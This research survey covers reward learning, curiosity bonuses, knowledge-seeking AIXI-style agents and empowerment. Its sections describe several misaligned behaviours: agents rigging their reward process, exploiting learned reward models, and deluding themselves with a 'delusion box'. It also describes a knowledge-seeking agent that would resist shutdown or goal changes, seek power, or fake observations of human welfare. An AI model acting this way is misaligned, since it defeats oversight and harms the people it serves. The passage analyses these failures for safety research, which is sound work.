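Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. White's victory still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

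In the riggable case, suppose that asking the mother also costs 1, whatever the goal turns out to be:

| | Reward if the goal is banking | Reward if the goal is medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father would earn 1 more than asking the mother under either goal. But the child asks the mother, because it knows that doing so will make banking the goal, for a reward of 9, while asking the father will make medicine the goal, for a reward of 1.

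Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes a choice like this. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss. Without that relabelling, a particular riggable process may cause no such loss.

### The counterfactual remedy

Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward they write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent can write on the paper too. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written if they had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper. Armstrong and colleagues generalise this by choosing a default policy and using the reward function that the agent would have learned under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

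They tested the idea with Q-learning on a small grid, where the agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step cost 0.1. The father was closer than the mother, and an agent that asked neither parent gave each goal a weight of one half. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated her answer as correct. The table gives the expected reward from each agent's best policy:

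| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and random | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random but always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it walked to her anyway because only hearing the answer would make banking its goal. In the second row, it avoided both parents because either would have told it to become a doctor, and by not asking it could keep counting half the value of the money.

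The remedy leaves much of the work to the designer, who must choose a default policy and define exactly what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

### Could a curious agent keep its predictor ignorant?

Curiosity has no correct reward function for the agent to discover. The bonus should depend on the agent's past, because otherwise it would never fade. But it rewards the agent for its predictor's errors, so an agent that foresees how the states it visits will train the predictor might get more reward by keeping the predictor inaccurate.

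Most curious agents treat the current bonus as fixed. The policy learns which places have given high bonuses, but gets little evidence that its own visits will lower those bonuses. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to protect the bonus is hidden.

A simple count bonus gives the agent little to exploit. The tenth visit to a room gives the same reward whenever it happens, and the agent can keep the count low only by staying away, in which case it receives no bonus.

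When the bonus comes from a neural network, however, forgetting can restore it. Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, and the bonus halves with each later visit. A nearby corridor gives no bonus, but training on images of the corridor makes the predictor forget the room, so the room's bonus returns to 1. An agent that treats bonuses as fixed never chooses the corridor, because the room's bonus never reaches zero, and it collects less than 2 in total. An agent that foresees the forgetting can alternate between the two and collect 50 in 100 steps, though its predictor never improves for long. It can do this without a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent falsify its own observations.

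This example is inferred from how the methods work, not from an experiment. SOFE shows the policy the state of its reward model, which would supply some of the information needed for such a strategy. A policy that could see how much the predictor has learned, and that was trained to value rewards far enough ahead, could learn which actions make the predictor forget. Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't test for this.

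Hiding the reward model from the policy might not prevent the problem either. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the agents received no observations, but the outer loop still found cooperative ones. A fixed habit of alternating between the room and the corridor would also work if the agent couldn't observe the predictor. A developer who ran many curious agents and kept those with the highest total bonus might therefore select for this habit without knowing it. Selecting by game score would not directly favor the habit.

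The closest tested case has the opposite reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for avoiding surprise:

i = log p(s)

Here p is the probability of the new state according to a model fitted to what the agent has seen so far in the episode. The policy also receives the model's parameters. This agent gains by giving its model data that make later states less surprising. For example, a robot that builds a shelter will find the inside unfamiliar at first, but will then see much the same thing every day, while the weather outside keeps changing.

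In one test, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room, and the doors leading there moved between episodes. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors, and experienced much less later. It learned this strategy only when the researchers added a count bonus to make it explore.

So an agent can learn to give up reward now for better rewards from a changing model later. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from influencing what the model learned, because the safe room would have been calmer in any case. It also doesn't show whether a curious agent would learn the reverse strategy and prevent its model from improving.

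### Bonuses that charge for forgetting

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, study agents that plan through their own learning. They treat everything the agent has experienced as part of its current state, so the best strategy takes into account what the agent will know later. They then ask which bonuses can't mislead such an agent, and prove that the bonus must have the form

i = γφ(history after the step) − φ(history before the step)

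where φ, called a potential, is a score for the whole history. With any bonus of this form, the best strategy for learning is the same as it would be without the bonus. For any other form, there is some environment in which the bonus misleads the agent.

In the corridor example, let φ be minus the prediction error in the room, and let γ be 1. The first visit reduces the error from 1 to 0.5, so the agent receives 0.5. The corridor raises the error to 1 again, so the agent loses 0.5. Alternating between the room and the corridor therefore gives no net reward.

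Lidayan and colleagues tested the difference with a game that has two levers, one giving a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%. The better lever changed from game to game, and each game lasted ten pulls. An outer learning process trained an agent to play well over a whole game, with extra reward based on how often the agent had pulled whichever lever was first to give a reward.

When the researchers used this number of pulls directly as a bonus, the agent stayed with the first winning lever even when it was the bad one, and never learned the best strategy. When they used the same number as a potential, the agent learned faster than it did without a bonus and still reached the best strategy. So an agent trained over its whole lifetime can exploit a bonus that depends on its own history, and changing the form of the bonus can prevent this. In this test, though, the bonus followed a fixed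 rule and didn't come from a learned predictor.

They also prove that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the distortion φ causes eventually becomes negligible if φ has an upper limit and never falls. For curiosity, they suggest using the predictor's highest accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples as one potential, and adding a second that attracts the agent to new states. An agent that forgot something would then earn nothing for relearning it.

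They suggest replacing the examples regularly between episodes so that the agent doesn't stagnate. But if the new examples came from the agent's own recent experience, its policy would again help determine what the reward measures.

A bonus of this kind also can't be an agent's only reward, because over an endless run with discounting and a bounded φ, it adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. It can help an agent learn a task sooner, but it gives a purely curious agent no lasting reason to prefer one behavior over another.

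### Retraining reward models on a policy's own outputs

Developers of language models often use a similar loop. They train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then train the policy to write answers that it scores highly. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and it may find bad answers that score well. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A common remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model.

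Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with small language models. They replaced the people with a much larger reward model and compared its "true" score with the score the policy was trained on. In the first round, policies that had moved far from their starting point had negative true scores by the end. Retraining reduced the gap between the two scores in each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

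Retraining worked best when the reward model learned from the preferences collected in all rounds and the policy restarted from its original weights each time. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Fixing the reward model therefore may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it.

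Each round trained the policy only to score well on the current reward model. The policy got no reward for making high scores easier to get from the next one, so the experiment shows how the loop behaves while that incentive is hidden, not what would happen if an outer loop revealed it.

The preferences in this experiment came from outside the loop. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a case where the reward depends only on the model's own answers. The model answers a question several times and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches its most common one. The paper proves that training then pushes the model towards always giving that answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, training will eventually reduce its accuracy on that question to zero.

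Some methods without outside feedback avoid this collapse. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on comparisons between the policy's answers before and after each update. Both models improved, and the reward model matched GPT-4o on a standard test of judging answers. *Cooper* (2025) also updates its reward model during training and reports less exploitation than with a fixed one, but it relies on other language models for the updates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt too closely to each other can come to rely on the same shortcuts unless something outside the loop corrects them.

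A curious agent's predictor gets some outside correction because it learns from what actually happened in the environment, but only in the places the policy visits.

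## Knowledge-seeking agents in universal AI

An agent that could rewrite its own observations would avoid even that correction, because it could give itself whichever observations earned the most reward. Researchers in universal AI, the mathematical theory of agents with unlimited computing power, have asked which goals would lead an ideal agent to deceive itself this way. Such an agent updates its beliefs perfectly and forgets nothing, so any self-deception would come from its goal rather than from a weak predictor.

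### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, considers all computable environments, meaning every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops each program that contradicts what it has seen. It then plans ahead through possible actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, present AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour rather than as practical algorithms.

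Even AIXI can explore too little. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified version that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives any reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Trying the second action at the very start has a value of about 0.59, which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the value of another try is below 0.46, so the agent stops trying and never discovers if the action starts giving rewards at step 150.

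In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent with no reward signal. Its only goal is to learn which environment it is in, so it never has to choose between exploring and collecting reward.

### Four agents and a delusion box

The same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared this agent with three others built on the same AIXI-like design. The four agents differ only in what they value and how they weight the future:

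| Agent | What it values |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward it observes at each step |
| Goal-seeking | observations showing that it has reached its goal, worth half as much for each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | each observation that it predicts correctly |
| Knowledge-seeking | having ruled out as many environments as possible by a set number of steps from now |

Each agent has access to a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box applies the program to the world's output and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the output unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut a capable agent might find in reality, such as reprogramming the hardware that supplies its reward.

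The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward the agent could expect if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

1. If it uses the box, it expects at least P × 1 per step.
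2. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. This assumes that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box.
3. Using the box is therefore better when P > Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2/3. With r = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The second step uses a generous estimate of the value of honest behaviour, so the actual thresholds may be lower.

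The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, which it can fake. Later success is worth less, so the agent compares how long faking and real success would take. If the box can show the right observations in 3 steps and real success takes 10, faking is better once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent does best when it can predict everything it observes, and the box can make that possible. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes about −log₂ w mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis of initial weight w. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000 and the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then needs about 10 mistakes to conclude that it has a box, but about 1,000 to learn how its world works. It therefore finds the box first, sets it to show something predictable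 and stops observing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns less about the outside world if it uses the box to choose its own observations. Suppose it knows about the box and has eight hypotheses about the world outside, each predicting a different sequence of three bits. If it programs the box to show 000, all eight hypotheses remain possible, because the sequence came from its own program. If it leaves the box alone, the three bits it observes rule out seven of them. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box.

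They call these results "statements" and "arguments" because most of them fall short of theorems and proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the AI safety research institute MIRI, Orseau gives a simpler reason. An agent can easily fake a reward, but it can't surprise itself with data it wrote, because it already knows what it would write. Orseau suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal with this protection.

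The protection depends on the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring also studied environments that can alter an agent's memory, and Orseau says the agent would generally have trouble noticing such changes. An agent that could erase its memory of writing some data might then learn from that data as if it were new.

Orseau also points out that the 2011 agent works as intended only in worlds without randomness. Where there is randomness, it may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau accepts that this could count as a kind of self-delusion. Although the agent doesn't produce the static itself, it gets endless utility from it without learning anything.

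### Three ways to value an observation

The flaw lies in how the agent measures knowledge. Aslanides and colleagues set out three measures, using ξ(e) for the probability that the agent's combined hypotheses gave to an observation e:

- The Square agent receives −ξ(e).
- The Shannon agent receives −log₂ ξ(e), the observation's surprisal in bits.
- The Kullback-Leibler agent receives the entropy of its beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards.

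The Square and Shannon agents prefer observations to which they assigned low probability. The Kullback-Leibler agent prefers observations that make it more certain about which environment it is in. A single observation can make it less certain and so lower its utility, but its expected utility equals the expected information gain that practical agents estimate with ensembles.

Two coins show the difference. The agent knows that the first is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, which it considers equally likely.

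| Agent | Fair coin, every toss | Two-headed or two-tailed coin, first toss | Same coin, later tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Shannon | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The first toss of the second coin earns the Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents 1 bit each, because the result shows which coin it is. Only the Shannon agent keeps earning reward from tosses of the fair coin.

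In a world without randomness, the Square and Shannon agents seek knowledge too. Each hypothesis then predicts exactly one outcome, so the agent is unsure what will happen only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. If hypotheses can include chance, an improbable observation may be noise.

Another practical problem with the Shannon agent is that its utility has no upper limit. An observation with a probability of one in a million is worth about 20 bits, and less probable observations are worth more. A planner that requires the range of possible utilities therefore has to use a rough estimate. The Square agent avoids this problem because its utility always lies between −1 and 0.

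In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that the Kullback-Leibler agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI isn't guaranteed to learn this, because it may stop testing an action while its predictions about that action are still wrong.

### Hooked on noise

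Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of these agents in small mazes. Aslanides's *AIXIjs* presents the software through browser demonstrations. The agents considered a limited set of possible mazes instead of every computable world. They usually planned six steps ahead, simulating 600 possible futures for each decision.

In a test called "Hooked on noise", one tile near the start showed a random observation at every step, drawn from so many possibilities that each was less likely than anything else the agent expected to see. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored the maze.

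Another experiment showed how much the agents' behavior depends on their hypotheses. The maze had a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time when the agent stood on it. In one version, the agent knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's location, so it had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed at the dispenser, whose rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, while the Kullback-Leibler agent wandered at random. In the other version, the agent was unsure about each tile separately, so finding the dispenser gave it no information about the other tiles.

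Over 50 runs of 200 steps, the Kullback-Leibler agent explored an average of 77% of the maze in the first version and 99% in the second, while the Shannon agent explored 66% and 73%. Even an agent that ignores noise explores only while its hypotheses leave it something to learn.

### An alarm that may never ring

The most informative action can also lose out to a livelier one. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, published in October, test many intrinsic rewards on a machine with an alarm. The alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

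- If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then switches off.
- If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, partly at random. The agent already knows the rule behind them.

In both modes the agent notices the alarm if it rings. An agent that has inspected can write out a realistic record of playing, because it knows the display's rule and observes the same alarm. An agent that has played can't recover the answer it skipped, because an alarm that has been silent for a million steps might still ring. In the worst case it can only guess, with an error of 1/2 however long it waits. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration under the researchers' definition, which is based on whether one record can stand in for another in every possible world.

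They then work out what a perfect maximiser of each reward would do:

| Reward | With discounting or a fixed horizon | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | plays, if the horizon is at least 64 steps | no preference |
| Square or Shannon | plays | not analysed |
| Empowerment | plays | plays, judged by the long-run average |
| Information gain | inspects | no preference |

The display's variety raises the count bonus, and its randomness raises the Square and Shannon rewards. The display also responds to the agent's buttons, which raises empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations. None of these rewards depends on whether the agent learns anything about the alarm.

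Information gain favours inspecting only because inspecting delivers the information sooner. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. These beliefs contain 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and after ten silent opportunities it puts the chance of a future alarm at only about 1 in 1,000. In the end, it gains the full 2 bits on average, the same as an agent that inspects, so without discounting the two would earn equal total reward.

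Whether this tie is a failure depends on the standard. An agent that only needs to be right on average loses almost nothing by waiting, but Viteri and colleagues' standard also includes the rare world where the alarm rings after the period the agent has listened for.

### Paying for the journey or the destination

Viteri and colleagues also compare four ways of rewarding a change in belief. In their second example, a hidden code consists of four fair bits. One action reveals all four at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting, calculated from the four formulas. In the formulas, p is the new probability of each possible code and q the old one:

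| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier, the sum of (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, the sum of (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, the sum of \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards make the agent choose the action that teaches it less. They reward the size of each change in its beliefs, and three small changes can add up to more than one large one. With either information gain or the Brier reward, the total over all steps equals, on average, the difference between a score for the agent's final beliefs and a score for its initial ones, so splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces doesn't increase the expected total. The Hellinger and absolute rewards had both favoured inspecting the alarm, so success in one environment doesn't show that a reward is sound.

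Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain if the possible worlds, actions and observations are finite in number, the agent gives every world a nonzero initial probability, and it doesn't discount future rewards. The same holds for the Brier reward.

The proof uses the initial probability a of the least likely world. If the agent's average error across worlds is ε, its error in any world can't exceed ε/a. With a = 0.01 and an average error of 0.0001, the worst error is at most 0.01. But the alarm could ring after any of infinitely many delays, whose probabilities shrink towards zero. There is no smallest probability, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in some worlds is large.

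AIXI and related agents consider infinitely many environments, so this finite-world theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation, whereas a neural network might fail to find the best policy even when the reward is sound.

Viteri and colleagues construct another score that ranks strictly better exploration higher for any set of worlds, finite or infinite. No general algorithm can calculate it to any desired precision. In planning tests, a simplified version led to lower errors than the Brier reward on 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, but it had no wins in an earlier test. No score can help when the world forces a choice about what to learn, as in one of their examples, where the first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other permanently unavailable.

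### Mortal agents

An agent that does not use the delusion box may still have reasons to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also compare agents whose program the environment can read and rewrite, which makes these agents mortal. For reference, they define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program.

In one special case, the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent only with a simple program that always sets the reward to zero. With a delusion box, the agent earns the maximum reward at every step until it is replaced and nothing afterward, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's. In this example, it can fake its reward and still receive true information about the world, which lets it watch for threats.

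The prediction-seeking agent also has an incentive to survive, but using the delusion box blocks out the world, so it can't see danger coming. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place to delude itself, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

The knowledge-seeking agent has to do more than a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything. But to keep choosing informative actions, it must also stop the environment from changing its program. For the same reason, it would have grounds to resist people who wanted to switch it off or give it a different goal.

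A knowledge-seeking agent might also seek power. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward supply to take over, but more instruments, energy and computers would let it run more experiments.

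### Curiosity and the cat

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the Kullback-Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which would cut it off from everything it hasn't yet learned. In the MIRI interview, Orseau contrasts this with an agent whose only goal is to predict all its possible futures. That agent might enter a trap where every action leads to the same observation, since it would then predict perfectly.

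Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a harsher result for agents that explore in order to earn reward. It applies to asymptotically optimal agents, which in every computable environment eventually do as well as any agent could from the position they have reached. If no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, such an agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Incapacitated means that the agent no longer has recurring opportunities to bring about its own destruction, which the researchers consider a great loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world.

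The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after 50 attempts. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward for ever after the 51st attempt. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything that remains available.
2. If destruction remains available, some of those attempts carry at least a fixed risk of it. With a risk of 1% each time, the chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With endless attempts it falls to zero.

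One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out whether it could fly.

This result applies to agents that do well at every possible task, which is not the goal of a pure knowledge-seeking agent. But some of the doomed agents explore in the same way. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one named Inq, which usually maximises reward but sometimes starts an "expedition" to gain information. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only learn a finite amount, and its chance of exploring falls towards zero.

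A falling chance of exploring doesn't make Inq safe, because an agent can explore ever more rarely and still do so infinitely often. For example, it could explore with probability 1/t at step t. Inq's expeditions may also be less cautious than a pure knowledge-seeking agent's plans, since each one maximises only what Inq learns before the expedition ends. Inq could choose to leap into a volcano on a one-step expedition, because the knowledge it would lose afterwards doesn't count against the leap.

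Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Its safety while exploring depends on the mentor, whom the designer must trust not to cause a disaster. Mentee gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best possible policy.

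### A goal with no place for people

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as designed. But it is designed only to learn, and none of its three possible utilities contains a term for people. It has no reason to prefer a harmless experiment to one that would injure someone and teach it just as much, and it prefers the harmful experiment if that would teach it slightly more.

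Such an agent might keep people alive because they are complicated and hard to predict. But they would be safe only as long as the agent learned more from watching them than from dissecting them or using their resources for something else. The Kullback-Leibler agent would also have less reason to observe people as it learned to predict them, just as it has no reason to toss the second coin more than once.

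A designer could add a term for human welfare to the agent's goal. But if the agent judged welfare from its observations, it could program the delusion box to show healthy, happy people, just as the goal-seeking agent fakes its own success. The agent would still have a reason to observe the real world, since part of its goal is to gain knowledge, but the welfare term would reward it for using the box instead.

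## Empowerment as a reward for influence over the future

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it observes later. An agent rewarded for empowerment would want instruments, energy and computers for the options they give it, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent would want them for what they could help it learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain that it was meant to capture what the drives to accumulate money, lead a gang and stay healthy have in common, which they identify as control over one's environment.

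### Mutual information and channel capacity

Mutual information is the average amount by which uncertainty about one thing falls when someone observes another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. An unseen flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a witness always reports the result correctly, no entropy remains once the report is known, so the result and the report share 1 bit of mutual information. If the witness is right only 75% of the time, the mutual information is 0.19 bits, and if the witness guesses, it is zero.

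A channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the most mutual information its input and output can share, given a free choice of how often to send each input. Empowerment treats the world as a channel, with the agent's next n actions as the input and its observation n steps later as the output:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all choices of p(a)

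Here s is the current state, A the sequence of actions, S′ the later observation, and p(a) the probability of choosing each sequence. The best p(a) is used only to score the state. An agent can move to a state with high empowerment and then do nothing, because the score depends on what the agent could do there.

### Counting reachable outcomes

In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in n steps. Take an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that observes its own position. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Over two steps it has 25 possible sequences, but many of them end on the same square:

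| Starting place | Squares it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| A locked cell | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises empowerment on this grid goes to the centre and stays there.

Empowerment can also identify useful places. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that can drive around a small grid and pick up or drop off a passenger. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination, because the taxi had an extra way to change the world there. The taxi has to visit both places to deliver a passenger, but the calculation included no reward for deliveries.

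Counting actions instead of outcomes would overstate an agent's influence when many actions lead to the same state. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information between its actions and the outcome is only about 0.056 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) If it instead gives the last action a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among the other 99, the two outcomes become equally likely. The mutual information is then log 2, or about 0.69 nats. This is the capacity, and unlike the value for uniform choice, it reflects the agent's two real options.

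### Calculating it exactly

The standard way to find the capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which needs to know how likely each outcome is after each sequence of actions:

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate d, the KL divergence between the outcomes it produces and the outcomes of the current mixture of all sequences. A sequence with distinctive outcomes has a high d.
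3. Multiply each sequence's probability by exp(d), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average d stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

With the 100 actions, the first round gives d = log(1/0.99) for each of the 99 similar actions and log(1/0.01) for the last one. Multiplying by exp(d) gives the 99 actions together the same weight as the last one, so the algorithm finds the answer in one round.

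Empowerment is hard to compute over many steps because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. An agent with five actions has 125 sequences of three steps but almost 10 million of ten steps. In the version Jung and colleagues use, the work in each round of the calculation grows with the square of the number of sequences.

In worlds without randomness, Salge and colleagues try a random sample of action sequences and count the different outcomes. This can underestimate empowerment but never overestimate it. If one outcome follows 91% of sequences and nine others follow 1% each, a sample of 100 sequences finds about 6.7 of the ten outcomes on average.

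### A lower bound from guessing the actions

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate empowerment from images without listing every state. They train a decoder, a network that sees where the agent started and finished and guesses which actions it took in between. This is the job of ICM's inverse model, extended over several steps. If q is the probability the decoder gives to the actual actions, then

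I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A) + average of log q

The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent tries sequences of actions and records where they lead.
2. The decoder trains on these records to identify the actions.
3. A second network shifts towards sequences that the decoder can identify from their results, while keeping its choices varied. It also learns to output an estimate of each state's empowerment.

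The bound is exact only if the decoder's probabilities are correct. A poor decoder makes the agent overlook influence it has. Suppose four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's influence is 2 bits. If the decoder can tell only whether a move was horizontal or vertical, it gives the actual move a probability of one half, and the bound falls to 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The bound also falls if the feature network omits something the agent can change. Mohamed and Rezende train the features together with the other networks, so the features may improve, but the reward changes as they do.

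They compared the bound with exact values in small worlds of at most 400 states, using a horizon of five steps and 20-by-20-pixel images. In a world with two rooms, the bound and the exact values had a correlation of 1.00, with an R² of 0.90, and both methods gave the highest value to the same places. They then demonstrated the method in worlds too large for an exact calculation. An agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to keep the lava out, and another learned to stay away from a predator. In a third world, the most valuable place was near a key until the agent picked it up, and near the locked door afterwards.

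### Estimates from a learned forward model

An agent can also estimate empowerment from its own forward model. It predicts the outcome of each sequence of actions, then runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the predictions. Jung and colleagues did this with Gaussian processes, which predict both an average outcome and how uncertain it is. The empowerment estimate depends on the quality of both predictions.

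If two buttons do nothing, a model trained on little data may still predict that they move the agent to positions 0.1 apart. When the predictions correctly allow for an error of about 1, the two outcomes look almost identical and the estimated empowerment is about 0.002 bits. When they allow for an error of only 0.01, the outcomes look distinct and the estimate rises to almost 1 bit, so the agent is rewarded for influence it doesn't have. Jung and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their experiments, where assuming too little noise made empowerment look close to its maximum everywhere.

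This mistake may last longer than a mistake in a curiosity reward. A curious agent gets its reward by observing an outcome, and its model can learn from that outcome. An agent rewarded for empowerment can earn its reward by standing next to the buttons without pressing them, so it may never collect the data that would show they do nothing.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent may take a place it hasn't explored for a noisy one and avoid it, although it could have learned to control what happens there. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues deliberately give uncertain places a higher score:

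adjusted score = c + u(log N − c)

Here c is the estimated empowerment, N is the number of action sequences, and u is the model's uncertainty, scaled from 0 to 1. A completely unknown place gets the highest possible score, log N, as if every sequence led somewhere different. This bonus is a kind of curiosity reward that fades as the model learns.

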